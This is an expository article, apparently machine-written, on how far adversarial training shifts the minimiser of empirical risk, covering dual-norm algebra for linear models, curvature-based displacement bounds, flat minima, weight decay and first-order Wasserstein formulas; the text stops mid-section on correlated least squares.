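# How far adversarial training moves the minimiser of the empirical risk

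## The two minimisers and how the distance between them is measured

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do little damage. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the unaltered training examples. Adversarial training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss when an imagined adversary shifts each input, up to a fixed limit, in whatever way raises the loss most. Both methods use the same data, model and loss function, but they usually choose different parameters.

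Researchers took up adversarial training after finding that neural networks misclassify images with changes too slight for a person to notice. Its use raised the concern that robustness might reduce accuracy. Any loss of accuracy depends on how far adversarial training moves the model from the one that ordinary training would have produced.

### The two risks

Take n training examples (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a vector of inputs and y_i is the label or number to predict. Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. The clean risk is the plain average:

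R_0(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

The adversarial risk needs two further ingredients, a norm ‖·‖ to measure the size of a shift and a radius ε, the largest shift allowed:

R_ε(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x_i + δ_i, y_i)

The adversary chooses each δ_i separately, with full knowledge of θ, and cannot change the labels. A clean minimiser θ_0 minimises R_0, an adversarial minimiser θ_ε minimises R_ε, and the displacement is the distance between them. The difference R_ε(θ) − R_0(θ) is the adversarial penalty at θ. It is never negative, because the adversary can always leave a point unchanged. Morris and Murray (2024) call this penalty the adversarial deficit in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. The population versions of both risks replace the average over examples with an expectation over the data distribution.

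*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this minimum over a maximum the usual statement of adversarial training, and traces its form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. Huang, Xu and colleagues had already trained networks on a finite-sample version in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015).

The norm is a modelling choice. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε at once. Under an ℓ2 attack, the shift must have Euclidean length at most ε, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. For images, Mądry and colleagues want the allowed set to capture what looks the same to a person. They use ℓ∞ but acknowledge that better notions of similarity are worth looking for.

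### Linear models, where the inner maximum disappears

In a neural network, the inner maximum is hard to compute, so practitioners approximate it with repeated gradient steps on the input. In a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact maximum, which is why much of what we know about displacement comes from linear models.

Let the model predict w·x. A shift δ changes the prediction by w·δ, so everything turns on how large w·δ can get. The dual norm answers that by definition:

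‖w‖∗ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of w·δ

With radius ε the largest change is ε‖w‖∗. The adversary can also use −δ, or a shorter δ, so w·δ can take any value between −ε‖w‖∗ and +ε‖w‖∗ and no value outside that interval. Now take squared loss. The residual r = y − w·x becomes r − w·δ, and the adversary makes it largest in size by pushing away from zero, which gives |r| + ε‖w‖∗. Hence

R_ε(w) = (1/n) Σ_i (|y_i − w·x_i| + ε‖w‖∗)²

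Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) start from this form in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. They also prove more generally that, for any convex, lower-semicontinuous loss of the linear prediction, the worst shift is at one of the two ends of the interval.

Classification follows the same route. Let y be +1 or −1 and let the loss be a decreasing function of the signed score y(w·x), which is positive when the model gets the label right. The logistic and hinge losses are of this kind; the literature calls them margin losses and calls the signed score the margin. The adversary lowers the signed score as far as possible, so the loss on each example becomes

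ℓ(y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖∗)

Dividing the absolute value of the score by the dual norm ‖w‖∗ gives the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attack norm, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A correctly classified point is therefore safe when that distance exceeds ε. If the model has an intercept, the adversary cannot change it, and the dual norm covers only the weights that multiply inputs.

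For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is ℓ2, and the best shift points along w. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. The adversary moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so each coordinate contributes ε|w_j|.

For w = (3, −4), x = (1, 1) and y = 2, the prediction is −1, the residual is 3 and the clean loss is 9. With ε = 0.1, an ℓ2 adversary raises the residual to 3.5 and the loss to 12.25, because the dual norm of w is 5. For an ℓ∞ adversary the dual norm is 7, so the residual rises to 3.7 and the loss to 13.69. The gap between the norms widens with dimension. If d equal weights have Euclidean length 1, their ℓ1 norm is √d, so the same ε lets an ℓ∞ adversary move the prediction √d times as far as an ℓ2 adversary can.

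Multiplying out the square gives the adversarial penalty for linear regression:

R_ε(w) − R_0(w) = 2ε‖w‖∗ · (average |residual|) + ε²‖w‖∗²

So the adversary acts rather like a penalty on large weights. The leading term of this penalty depends on how badly the model fits, unlike the fixed penalties of ridge regression and the lasso.

### Measures of displacement

The most direct measure is the parameter distance ‖θ_ε − θ_0‖. It is also the easiest to obtain by calculus, for instance when the clean risk is strongly convex, meaning that it rises at least quadratically away from its minimiser. For linear classifiers, the angle between w_ε and w_0 is often more informative, because without an intercept the direction of w alone determines the boundary.

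When the classifier is an arbitrary region A of input space (label 1 inside, label 0 outside), it has no parameters to compare. The usual tool there is the Hausdorff distance: from each point of either region, measure how far it is to the other region, and take the largest such distance. Over all of space this can be useless. Two half-planes whose edges cross at one degree are infinitely far apart, because the edges go on diverging for ever. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, therefore localise it to a bounded window K:

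d_K(A, B) = the larger of: sup over x in A∩K of d(x, B), and sup over x in B∩K of d(x, A)

Only the starting points have to lie in K. Cutting both regions down to K first could make the distance infinite again, because one region may overlap K while the other does not. For the two half-planes, with K a disc of radius R centred on the crossing point, the distance is R times the sine of one degree, or about 0.017R.

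Another measure compares only the two models' predictions. For classification, it is the share of inputs that the models label differently, and for regression, it is the root mean square of (w_ε − w_0)·x over the data.

One of these measures can be large while another is zero. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights and intercept by ten moves the parameters by nine times their original length, but the angle is zero and the boundary and labels stay the same. An adversary can't cause any more errors than before, because the signed scores and ε‖w‖∗ all grow tenfold. A logistic model does become more confident, so an input with a score of 0.5 goes from probability 0.62 of label 1 to 0.99. A small change in the parameters can also move the boundary a long way. In one dimension the boundary of wx + b is at −b/w, so with w = 0.01 a change of 0.01 in b moves it by a whole unit. Parameter distance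 is even less reliable in neural networks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameter vector but not the function.

Two measures of how far a boundary has moved can give very different values. If a region in the plane gains a disc of radius 0.01 lying 5 units away, the area of disagreement between the old and new regions is about 0.0003, but the Hausdorff distance is about 5. Morris and Murray therefore consider convergence in Hausdorff distance much stronger than the earlier results, which controlled only the volume of disagreement. Hausdorff convergence rules out stray pieces like this disc, at least inside the window.

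### The gap in risk is a separate quantity

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, ask how much an adversary raises the lowest achievable risk and how it changes the best classifier. The risk can rise substantially even when the best classifier stays the same. For example, suppose two equally likely classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and +1. The best threshold is zero without an adversary and, by symmetry, stays at zero for every adversarial radius ε below 1, so the distance between the two minimisers is zero. The lowest achievable error still rises, from 16% without an adversary to 31% at ε = 0.5.

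A large displacement can also accompany a tiny gap in risk. The gap cannot exceed the adversarial penalty at θ_0, because θ_0 is still an available choice. If the loss varies smoothly with the input, that penalty shrinks with ε. No such bound automatically applies to the displacement. If the clean risk is nearly flat around its minimum, even a small penalty can move the minimiser a long way.

### Several minimisers, or none

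There is often more than one minimiser. A linear model with more weights than examples can usually fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and such ties matter a great deal at small radii. If the classifier may be any region, its clean risk on a finite sample depends only on the labels it assigns to the sampled points, so all regions that agree on those points have the same risk. For the full distribution, ties remain only where both labels are equally likely. Morris and Murray define a largest and a smallest Bayes classifier (a classifier with the lowest possible clean error) according to whether the region includes those points.

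A Bayes classifier is unique at most up to sets of probability zero, but the Hausdorff distance is sensitive to those sets. Adding one isolated point leaves the clean risk unchanged and can change the distance by any amount. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by always representing the Bayes classifier as the set where label 1 is strictly more likely.

A minimiser may also not exist, as in logistic regression on data that a line separates perfectly, where larger weights always lower the loss. Pydi and Jog therefore include "if it exists" in their definition of the optimal adversarial hypothesis.

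When either risk has more than one minimiser, displacement has to mean a distance between sets. A natural version is the distance from θ_ε to the nearest clean minimiser, taking the largest such distance if there are several θ_ε. This distance can be zero even if a particular clean training run and a particular adversarial one end far apart.

### The scale of the radius and the kind of adversary

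Whether a radius of ε = 0.1 is small or large depends on the scale of the data, which can be judged by the typical length of an input, the spread of each feature or the distance between the classes. If we multiply all inputs and ε by c and divide a linear model's weights by c, every prediction and both risks stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues use one hundredth of the average input norm as a reference radius in one of their comparisons. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and test ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 10/255, which is at most 4% of a pixel's range. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable either. Their CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each, so an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 2.2 to contain every shift that the ℓ∞ radius of 10/255 permits. A single ε also makes little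 sense for a table with one column in metres and another in millimetres, unless the columns are standardised first.

The adversary so far can shift each point by at most ε. Distributionally robust optimisation studies another adversary, who can replace the data distribution with any other inside a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The p-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest shift, measured by its p-th power mean, that turns one into the other. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) writes this as adding a random shift Z to the data, with the average of ‖Z‖^p at most ε^p. Because only the average is limited, the adversary can shift some points less and others more. Bai and colleagues describe an attacker who barely changes images near the decision boundary and makes larger changes to those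 far from it. As p goes to infinity, the limit on the average becomes a limit on every shift, and Pydi and Jog prove that the two adversaries then inflict the same risk. For finite p, the distributional adversary is at least as strong and can be strictly stronger. Suppose class 0 is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, class 1 always sits at 0, and both are equally likely. At ε = 0.3, the best classifier errs 30% of the time against the pointwise adversary, but a 1-Wasserstein adversary can make the classes identical and force an error rate of 50%. (Pydi and Jog use this pair with ε = 3/4, but their own formula then gives 50% against the pointwise adversary too.) In linear regression, a 2-Wasserstein adversary turns the risk into (root mean squared residual + ε‖w‖∗)², which pools the residuals, whereas the pointwise risk uses each absolute residual separately. The two adversaries therefore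 generally have different minimisers at the same ε, and a bound on the displacement under one need not hold under the other.

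## How far the minimiser can move: bounds from curvature

When the clean risk rises steeply in every direction from θ_0, a weak adversary cannot move the minimiser far, because the extra clean loss at a distant parameter outweighs any gain in robustness. Curvature therefore lets us bound the displacement by bounding the adversarial penalty. The bound on the displacement shrinks like √ε if we know only the size of the penalty at θ_0, and like ε if we also know how quickly the penalty varies with the parameters.

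### The square-root bound

Two constants enter the bound. L limits the effect of the input on the loss at θ_0: shifting an input by a distance s changes its loss by at most Ls. The other constant, λ, measures curvature. If the loss is λ-strongly convex in the parameters, then for every θ

R_0(θ) ≥ R_0(θ_0) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖²

Under these assumptions Pydi and Jog prove that

‖θ_ε − θ_0‖ ≤ √(2εL/λ)

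Write D for the displacement ‖θ_ε − θ_0‖. The proof is a chain of four inequalities:

R_0(θ_0) + (λ/2)D² ≤ R_0(θ_ε) ≤ R_ε(θ_ε) ≤ R_ε(θ_0) ≤ R_0(θ_0) + εL

The first step is the growth inequality above at θ = θ_ε. The second holds because the adversarial penalty is never negative, and the third because θ_ε minimises R_ε. The last inequality holds because no input moves by more than ε, so no example's loss rises by more than εL. Subtracting R_0(θ_0) from both ends gives (λ/2)D² ≤ εL, which rearranges to the bound. (The last line of the published proof has a stray Hessian factor, apparently a misprint.) The argument also works against a 1-Wasserstein adversary, since an average shift of at most ε raises the average loss by at most εL.

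The proof uses εL only as an upper bound on the adversarial penalty at θ_0, so we can replace εL with the penalty itself. This helps with squared loss, which has no global Lipschitz constant in the input. For linear regression, we can compute the penalty exactly from the clean fit's residuals and the dual norm of its weights.

Pydi and Jog assume more than their proof uses. They assume that each example's loss is λ-strongly convex in θ for every input. A maximum of λ-strongly convex functions is also λ-strongly convex, so R_ε is λ-strongly convex, as R_0 is, and R_ε(θ_0) exceeds R_ε(θ_ε) by at least (λ/2)D². Adding this inequality to the chain doubles the left-hand side and improves the bound to √(εL/λ).

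Without a further assumption, nothing better is possible. Take one parameter θ, one training example at x = 0 and the loss

ℓ(θ; x) = θ²/2 + max(0, |x| − θ√|x|)

This is 1-strongly convex in θ for every x, and at θ = 0 it equals |x|, so L = λ = 1. The clean risk is θ²/2, which is minimised at 0. The adversary moves x by a distance ε, and for θ up to √ε the adversarial risk becomes (θ − √ε)²/2 + ε/2. Beyond √ε it is θ²/2, which increases with θ. The adversarial minimiser is therefore √ε, so the displacement is exactly √(εL/λ), or 0.1 when ε = 0.01.

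The square root appears whenever we know only that two objectives have similar values. *Private estimation algorithms for stochastic block models and mixture models* (2023) has a lemma that gives such a bound for neighbouring datasets. If the objectives differ by at most α, in a suitable sense, and have curvature κ, the distance between their minimisers is at most √(12α/κ).

### The linear bound

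The loss in that example is contrived, because its slope in θ changes infinitely fast as x leaves zero, which smooth losses do not allow. Suppose that shifting an input by s changes the parameter gradient of its loss by at most Ms. For any fixed shift δ of length at most ε, the change in loss, ℓ(θ; x + δ) − ℓ(θ; x), then has a gradient in θ of length at most εM, so it is Lipschitz in θ with constant εM. Taking the maximum over δ and averaging over examples cannot increase this constant, so it also holds for the adversarial penalty P(θ). *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) contains a similar quantity, the irregular part of the adversarial loss's parameter gradient, which is also proportional to ε.

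The displacement now follows from splitting the rise in clean risk into two parts:

(λ/2)D² ≤ R_0(θ_ε) − R_0(θ_0) = [R_ε(θ_ε) − R_ε(θ_0)] + [P(θ_0) − P(θ_ε)] ≤ 0 + εM·D

Dividing by D gives D ≤ 2εM/λ. If R_ε is also λ-strongly convex, the first bracket is at most −(λ/2)D² rather than 0, and the bound halves to εM/λ. Pydi and Jog's assumption on the loss already guarantees this strong convexity.

The improvement comes from the second bracket, which contains only the difference in penalty between two parameters. A penalty of any size would leave the minimiser in place if it were the same at every parameter. The square-root argument instead compares the penalty at θ_0 with zero, as if the adversary might do no damage at θ_ε.

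With L = M = λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, Pydi and Jog's square-root bound is 0.141 and the linear bound is 0.01. Dividing ε by 100 reduces them to 0.0141 and 0.0001. The square-root bound is smaller when ε exceeds 2λL/M². If M were 100 and the other constants stayed at 1, that would happen at every radius above 0.0002. The main advantage of the square-root bound is that it requires knowing only the damage the adversary can do at one known parameter. The linear bound also requires control over how that damage varies between θ_0 and θ_ε.

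A regression with a single weight w shows how loose each bound can be. Two examples share the input x = 1 and have targets 0.5 and 1.5. The clean risk is (w − 1)² + 0.25, so w_0 = 1 and λ = 2. For w between 0.5 and 1.5, the adversarial penalty is εw + ε²w². At ε = 0.01, the adversarial minimiser is 0.9949, a displacement of 0.0051. The square-root bound, with the exact penalty in place of εL, gives 0.10, and the linear bound gives 0.0052.

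Similar bounds hold for perturbed minimisation problems in general. Bonnans and Shapiro surveyed the theory in *Optimization Problems with perturbations* (1998), and *Let data talk* (2023) restates the result used here. Suppose an objective grows by at least c times the squared distance from its minimiser, and the difference between the old and new objectives is Lipschitz with constant l. Then any point whose new objective value is within τ of the minimum lies within l/c + √(τ/c) of the old minimiser. Setting c = λ/2 and l = εM recovers 2εM/λ, plus an extra √(2τ/λ) for training that stops short of the exact minimum. For example, with λ = 1, stopping when R_ε is within 0.0001 of its minimum adds 0.014 to the bound, which is more than an adversary with M = 1 and ε = 0.01 can move the minimiser.

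*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a gradient version of the bound, which it calls a classical stability lemma. If R_0 is smooth and λ-strongly convex, then any parameter θ lies within ‖∇R_0(θ)‖/λ of θ_0. Someone who has already trained a model adversarially can therefore bound its displacement by computing the clean gradient at θ_ε, without knowing L or M.

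Learning theorists use the same reasoning to bound the effect of changing one training example. Replacing one of n examples changes the risk by a function with Lipschitz constant 2G/n, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the parameters. The minimiser then moves by at most 2G/(nλ), as *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) shows for regularised risks. This is the linear bound with 2G/n in place of εM.

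### Why flat minima move far

Every bound so far has λ in the denominator. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes of ordinary training, minimisers can be unstable when the objective is flat near its minimum. To see how flatness changes the rate, suppose the clean risk grows with some power k > 1 of the distance:

R_0(θ) ≥ R_0(θ_0) + γ‖θ − θ_0‖^k

Strong convexity is the case k = 2 with γ = λ/2. With a Lipschitz penalty, the argument above now gives γD^k ≤ εM·D, and so

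D ≤ (εM/γ)^(1/(k−1))

For k = 4 this is proportional to the cube root of ε. If we know only that the penalty at θ_0 is at most εL, the exponent drops to 1/k.

As an example, we replace the adversarial penalty with εθ and compare the objectives (θ − 1)² + εθ and (θ − 1)⁴ + εθ. Both have their clean minimum at θ = 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives shifts of ε/2 and (ε/4)^(1/3), so at ε = 0.004 the quadratic minimum moves by 0.002 and the quartic minimum by 0.1. The table also includes a sixth-power objective and a radius a thousand times smaller.

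| Clean risk | Shift at ε = 0.004 | Shift at ε = 0.000004 |
|---|---|---|
| (θ − 1)² | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| (θ − 1)⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (θ − 1)⁶ | 0.23 | 0.058 |

The minimiser moves to the point where the slope of the clean risk cancels the constant push ε. At a distance d from the minimum, the quadratic's slope is 2d and the quartic's is 4d³. Moving the minimiser by 0.01 therefore takes an ε of 0.02 for the quadratic but only 0.000004 for the quartic. Cutting ε by a factor of a thousand shrinks the quartic's shift only tenfold. Because the quartic is so flat near its minimum, a shift of 0.1 adds just 0.0001 to the clean risk.

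Growth is both necessary and sufficient for such bounds. Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024), in *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers*, add an arbitrary linear function to an objective and look at minimisers within a ball around the original one. They prove that the shift is at most a constant times the perturbation's size raised to the power 1/(k−1) if and only if the objective grows with at least order k. This growth also guarantees the bound for all Lipschitz perturbations, and the objective need not be convex. Without it, the worst perturbation violates the bound, but an adversarial penalty is one particular perturbation and may not move a flat minimum.

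For a twice continuously differentiable risk, the Hessian H at the minimum determines whether the shift can be worse than linear. *Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential* (2012) calls a local minimum tilt-stable if small linear perturbations leave a single minimiser nearby, whose position is a Lipschitz function of the perturbation. For such a risk, a local minimum is tilt-stable exactly when H is positive definite there. The quartic's minimum is not tilt-stable because the second derivative there is zero.

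In several dimensions, λ is the curvature in the flattest direction. In linear regression with squared loss on two standardised, uncorrelated features, both eigenvalues of H are 2. If the features have a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 3.98 and 0.02, so the bound is a hundred times larger for the same M. Moving along the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other, which hardly changes the predictions. The minimiser moves as far as the bound allows only if the adversary pushes along that direction. The first-order formula for small radii takes the direction of the push into account.

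A risk can also have a kink at its minimum, which makes it sharper than quadratic there. If it rises at least as fast as γ‖θ − θ_0‖, then γD ≤ εM·D. So D = 0 whenever εM < γ, which means that a small enough adversary doesn't move the minimiser.

### Without strong convexity

Pydi and Jog consider bounds without strong convexity hard to obtain, because the clean risk may have several minimisers and the chosen one can then jump between them even with no adversary. Part of the linear bound still holds if the clean risk grows quadratically with the distance to the whole set of clean minimisers, as it does in linear regression with more weights than examples. If θ_0 is the clean minimiser nearest to the adversarial minimiser θ_ε, the same derivation shows that θ_ε lies within 2εM/λ of the set, where λ is now the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H. The adversary can still move θ_ε far along the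 set, which is how jumps arise at arbitrarily small radii.

Chen and Kelley (2024), in *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization*, study an adversary who perturbs the residuals instead of the inputs. For nonlinear problems they assume quadratic growth, a condition they take from the textbook by Bonnans and Shapiro (2000), *Perturbation Analysis of Optimization Problems*, and bound the distance from an ordinary solution to the nearest robust one by a multiple of ε. For linear least squares they prove a bound of the same order even when the ordinary solution isn't unique. If some solution fits the data exactly, the ordinary and robust solution sets coincide. These last two results don't carry over to an adversary who perturbs inputs. Chen and Kelley's penalty depends on the weights only through the residuals, so weights that give the same predictions get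 the same penalty. An input adversary's penalty also contains ε²‖w‖∗², which is lower for smaller weights even among perfect fits.

A non-convex risk may grow quadratically only within some distance ρ of θ_0. If 2εM/λ is less than ρ, the adversarial risk still has a local minimum within 2εM/λ of θ_0. *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (2022) gives a short proof of this for linear perturbations in finite dimensions. But the global adversarial minimum may be elsewhere, where the clean risk is slightly higher and the penalty lower. So for a neural network, we can at most infer from the curvature around a trained solution that there is a robust solution nearby, not that adversarial training will end there.

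### What weight decay changes

Logistic loss is convex, but its curvature falls to zero as the scores grow, so no single positive λ works everywhere. Pydi and Jog suggest adding a quadratic penalty to any loss that is convex but not strongly convex. In machine learning this is weight decay, which adds (μ/2)‖θ‖² to both risks. The curvature constant rises from λ to λ + μ, and the linear bound becomes εM/(λ + μ), which is finite even when λ = 0. Weight decay often lowers L too, because smaller weights make a linear model's loss less sensitive to the input.

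Both minimisers in the new bound, however, are minimisers of risks that include weight decay, so the clean one is no longer θ_0. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) bounds the distance from θ_0 to the new clean minimiser when the risk without weight decay has curvature of at least c_0. Weight decay shrinks the norm of the clean minimiser and moves it by at most 2μ/c_0 times the new norm. This allows a large move when c_0 is small, so weight decay can shift the minimiser of a flat risk as easily as an adversary can.

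Adding 0.02θ² (weight decay with μ = 0.04) to the quartic (θ − 1)⁴ moves the clean minimiser from 1 to 0.8. Adding εθ with ε = 0.004 then moves it to about 0.793. Weight decay therefore reduces the adversary's displacement of the minimiser from 0.1 to about 0.007, but the final parameter is about 0.207 from the original clean minimiser, roughly twice as far as the adversary alone moved it.

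## Small radii: the first-order formula and the cost of the shift

A curvature bound limits the size of the shift but does not give its direction, and the actual shift can be much smaller than the bound. At small radii, if the loss is smooth and the clean risk curves upwards in every direction from θ_0, a formula using only quantities at θ_0 gives the direction and size of the shift to leading order in ε.

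### Deriving the shift

If the input of one example moves by a short vector δ, its loss changes by about ∇_xℓ·δ. Here ∇_xℓ is the input gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. By the definition of the dual norm, the adversary can make this product as large as ε‖∇_xℓ‖∗. Averaging over the examples gives the adversarial penalty at small ε:

R_ε(θ) − R_0(θ) ≈ ε·G(θ), where G(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖∇_x ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)‖∗

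So a weak adversary has almost the same effect as a penalty on the average size of the input gradient.

The adversarial minimiser is the point where the slope of the clean risk cancels the slope of this penalty: ∇R_0(θ_ε) ≈ −ε∇G(θ_ε). The clean gradient is zero at θ_0, and close by it is about H(θ_ε − θ_0). Writing g for ∇G(θ_0), we get

θ_ε − θ_0 ≈ −εH⁻¹g

In the regression with a single weight and targets 0.5 and 1.5, G(w) = w near the clean minimiser, so g = 1, and H = 2. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives a shift of −0.0050, and the exact shift is −0.0051.

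The curvature H, the size of the input gradients, and the relative rate at which that size changes with the parameters determine the shift. The last two come from writing g as G(θ_0) times the gradient of log G. If the size doesn't change with the parameters, g is zero, however large the input gradients are.

Let h_i be the unit shift that raises the loss of example i fastest at θ_0. By the chain rule, g is also the average of ∇_θ∇_xℓ·h_i, the rate at which each example's parameter gradient changes as its input moves along h_i. If we attack every example once at θ_0, freeze the attacked inputs and retrain in the ordinary way, the new parameters are also θ_0 − εH⁻¹g, up to terms of order ε². The adversary's response to the new model therefore affects only those higher-order terms.

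Bartl and colleagues relate the shift to influence curves, a tool from robust statistics. An influence curve gives the rate at which an estimate changes when a chosen point gains a little weight. Moving an example removes weight from its old position and adds it at the new one. The first-order shift is the sum of the resulting changes in the estimate when each example moves along its attack direction.

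The derivation has a gap, because it differentiates an approximation. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, prove that if the second derivatives of the loss in the input are uniformly bounded, the true penalty differs from εG(θ) by at most a constant times ε², where the constant does not depend on θ. A minimiser of either objective then gives the other a value within order ε² of its minimum. But this determines the minimiser's position only to within order ε, which is the size of the shift itself. For example, θ²/2 + εθ has its minimum at −ε. Adding ε² sin(θ/ε), which is at most ε² in size, moves the minimum to about −1.28ε. A proof of the formula therefore has to control how the error in the penalty varies with θ as well as its size.

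### The theorem for Wasserstein adversaries

Bartl and colleagues supply such a proof for the p-Wasserstein adversary, for any finite p above 1. Let q = p/(p − 1) and define

G_q(θ) = (average of ‖∇_xℓ‖∗^q)^(1/q)

Their Theorem 2 covers the lowest achievable adversarial risk. It equals the lowest clean risk plus ε·G_q(θ_0), with an error that vanishes faster than ε. (If there are several clean minimisers, the one with the smallest G_q counts.) Their Theorem 5 covers the minimiser:

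(θ_ε − θ_0)/ε → −H⁻¹∇G_q(θ_0) as ε → 0

The conditions for Theorem 5 are roughly these:

- The loss is twice continuously differentiable, and its derivatives don't grow too fast for large inputs. The input gradient, for instance, may grow at most like the (p − 1)th power of the input's length.
- θ_0 lies in the interior of the allowed parameters, and H is invertible.
- Adversarial minimisers exist for small ε and converge to θ_0.
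- The input gradient at θ_0 is non-zero for almost every example, or else its derivative with respect to the parameters vanishes almost everywhere.
- The dual norm is strictly convex, which admits ℓ2 attacks but not ℓ∞ attacks.

The proof of Theorem 2 bounds the adversarial risk from above by keeping the parameter at θ_0, and gets a matching lower bound by considering one particular attack. For Theorem 5, Bartl and colleagues show that the clean gradient at θ_ε, divided by ε, tends to −∇G_q(θ_0). Since H is invertible, the clean gradient determines the parameter near θ_0, and the formula follows.

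The attack in the lower bound moves each example by ε(‖∇_xℓ‖∗/G_q)^(q−1). With p = 2 the exponent is 1, so an example whose input gradient is twice as large moves twice as far. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, base a training method for image classifiers on this attack. How far an image moves depends on G_2, which depends on the whole training set, so for every batch they update an estimate of G_2 from a random tenth of the training data.

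The theorem excludes p = 1 because the formula can fail there. Bartl and colleagues give a counterexample in which all the data sit at x = 0, inputs must stay between −1 and 1, and the loss is x². The input gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no first-order increase in risk. But the adversary can move a fraction ε of the data to 1, at an average shift of ε, and so raise the risk by ε. For p above 1, an adversary with the same radius ε can move only a fraction ε^p of the data that far, and the increase in risk is negligible next to ε.

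Logistic regression shows the same effect. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove that a 1-Wasserstein adversary who cannot change labels adds exactly ε‖w‖∗ to the risk, however well the model fits. The pointwise adversary adds about ε‖w‖∗ times the average probability the model gives the wrong label, which can be much less.

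### What the pointwise adversary needs

Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to the endpoint p = ∞, which the theorem does not cover. Here q = 1, so G_q is the average G, and the adversary moves every example by the full ε.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove the formula in this case for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They let the sample grow while ε shrinks. If ε shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, the adversary's shift outweighs sampling error and the limit is −εH⁻¹g. At exactly that rate, the shift appears as a bias in a central limit theorem. Besides smoothness, convexity and finite moments, they assume that H is invertible and that the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is nonzero with probability one.

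For squared loss, the last assumption means that almost no residual is exactly zero. The average G contains the absolute residuals, and the absolute value has a kink at zero, so g may not exist if many residuals are zero. Regression without noise violates the assumption completely. A few small residuals are harmless, because only those smaller than about ε change sign as the minimiser moves. With continuous noise, their share of the data is proportional to ε, so their effect on the shift is of order ε².

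### Least squares

The input gradient of (y − w·x)² is −2rw, where r is the residual, so its dual norm is 2|r|‖w‖∗. Let D be the average of xxᵀ, which makes H = 2D. Against a 2-Wasserstein adversary who may change only the features, Bartl and colleagues obtain

w_ε ≈ w_0 − ε·√R_0(w_0)·D⁻¹h(w_0)

The square root is the root mean squared residual of the clean fit. The vector h(w_0) is the gradient of the dual norm at w_0. It equals w_0/‖w_0‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack and the vector of signs of w_0 for an ℓ∞ attack.

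If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, D is the identity. An ℓ2 adversary then shrinks all coefficients by the same percentage, as ridge regression does, and an ℓ∞ adversary moves them all the same distance towards zero, as the lasso does. If the features are correlated, a coefficient can grow. Suppose w_0 = (1, 0.5), the features have correlation 0.9 and the root mean squared residual is 1. At ε = 0.01 an ℓ2 adversary lowers the first coefficient to about 0.974 and raises the second to about 0.519. Because the two features carry nearly the same information, spreading the weight more evenly between them reduces the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients and barely worsens the fit.

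Bartl and colleagues tested the ℓ∞ version on 2,000 simulated observations with ten coefficients between −3 and 1.5. They computed the exact robust solutions numerically and found a "remarkable fit" with the formula. But the test was easy because the ten features and the noise were independent normal variables with variance 1. D was therefore close to the identity, so every coefficient should have moved towards zero by about ε, and the factor D⁻¹, which causes the largest shifts, had little effect.

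For the pointwise adversary the formula becomes

w_ε ≈ w_0 − εD⁻¹[mean|r|·h(w_0) − ‖w_0‖∗·mean(sign(r)x)]

For the pointwise adversary, the mean absolute residual replaces the root mean square. It is never larger, and for normal residuals it is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times as large, so at the same ε the pointwise adversary moves the coefficients about 20% less.

The second term in the brackets has no counterpart in the Wasserstein formula. It vanishes in expectation if the noise is symmetric and independent of the features, but it matters for skewed noise. For example, if the noise is exponential with mean 1, shifted to have mean zero, and the features are centred, only 37% of the residuals are positive, so their average sign is −0.26. With ‖w_0‖∗ = 5 and ε = 0.01, the intercept falls by 0.013. It falls because the adversary's penalty grows with the absolute residuals, and minimising absolute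 residuals fits the median, which is below the mean for this noise.

### Two correlated features

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise is independent and normal with variance 1. Suppose also that the sample is large enough to replace averages with expectations, and that the adversary uses an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.01. The mean absolute residual is 0.798 and the sign term vanishes, so the shift is −0.00798·D⁻¹ times the vector of signs.

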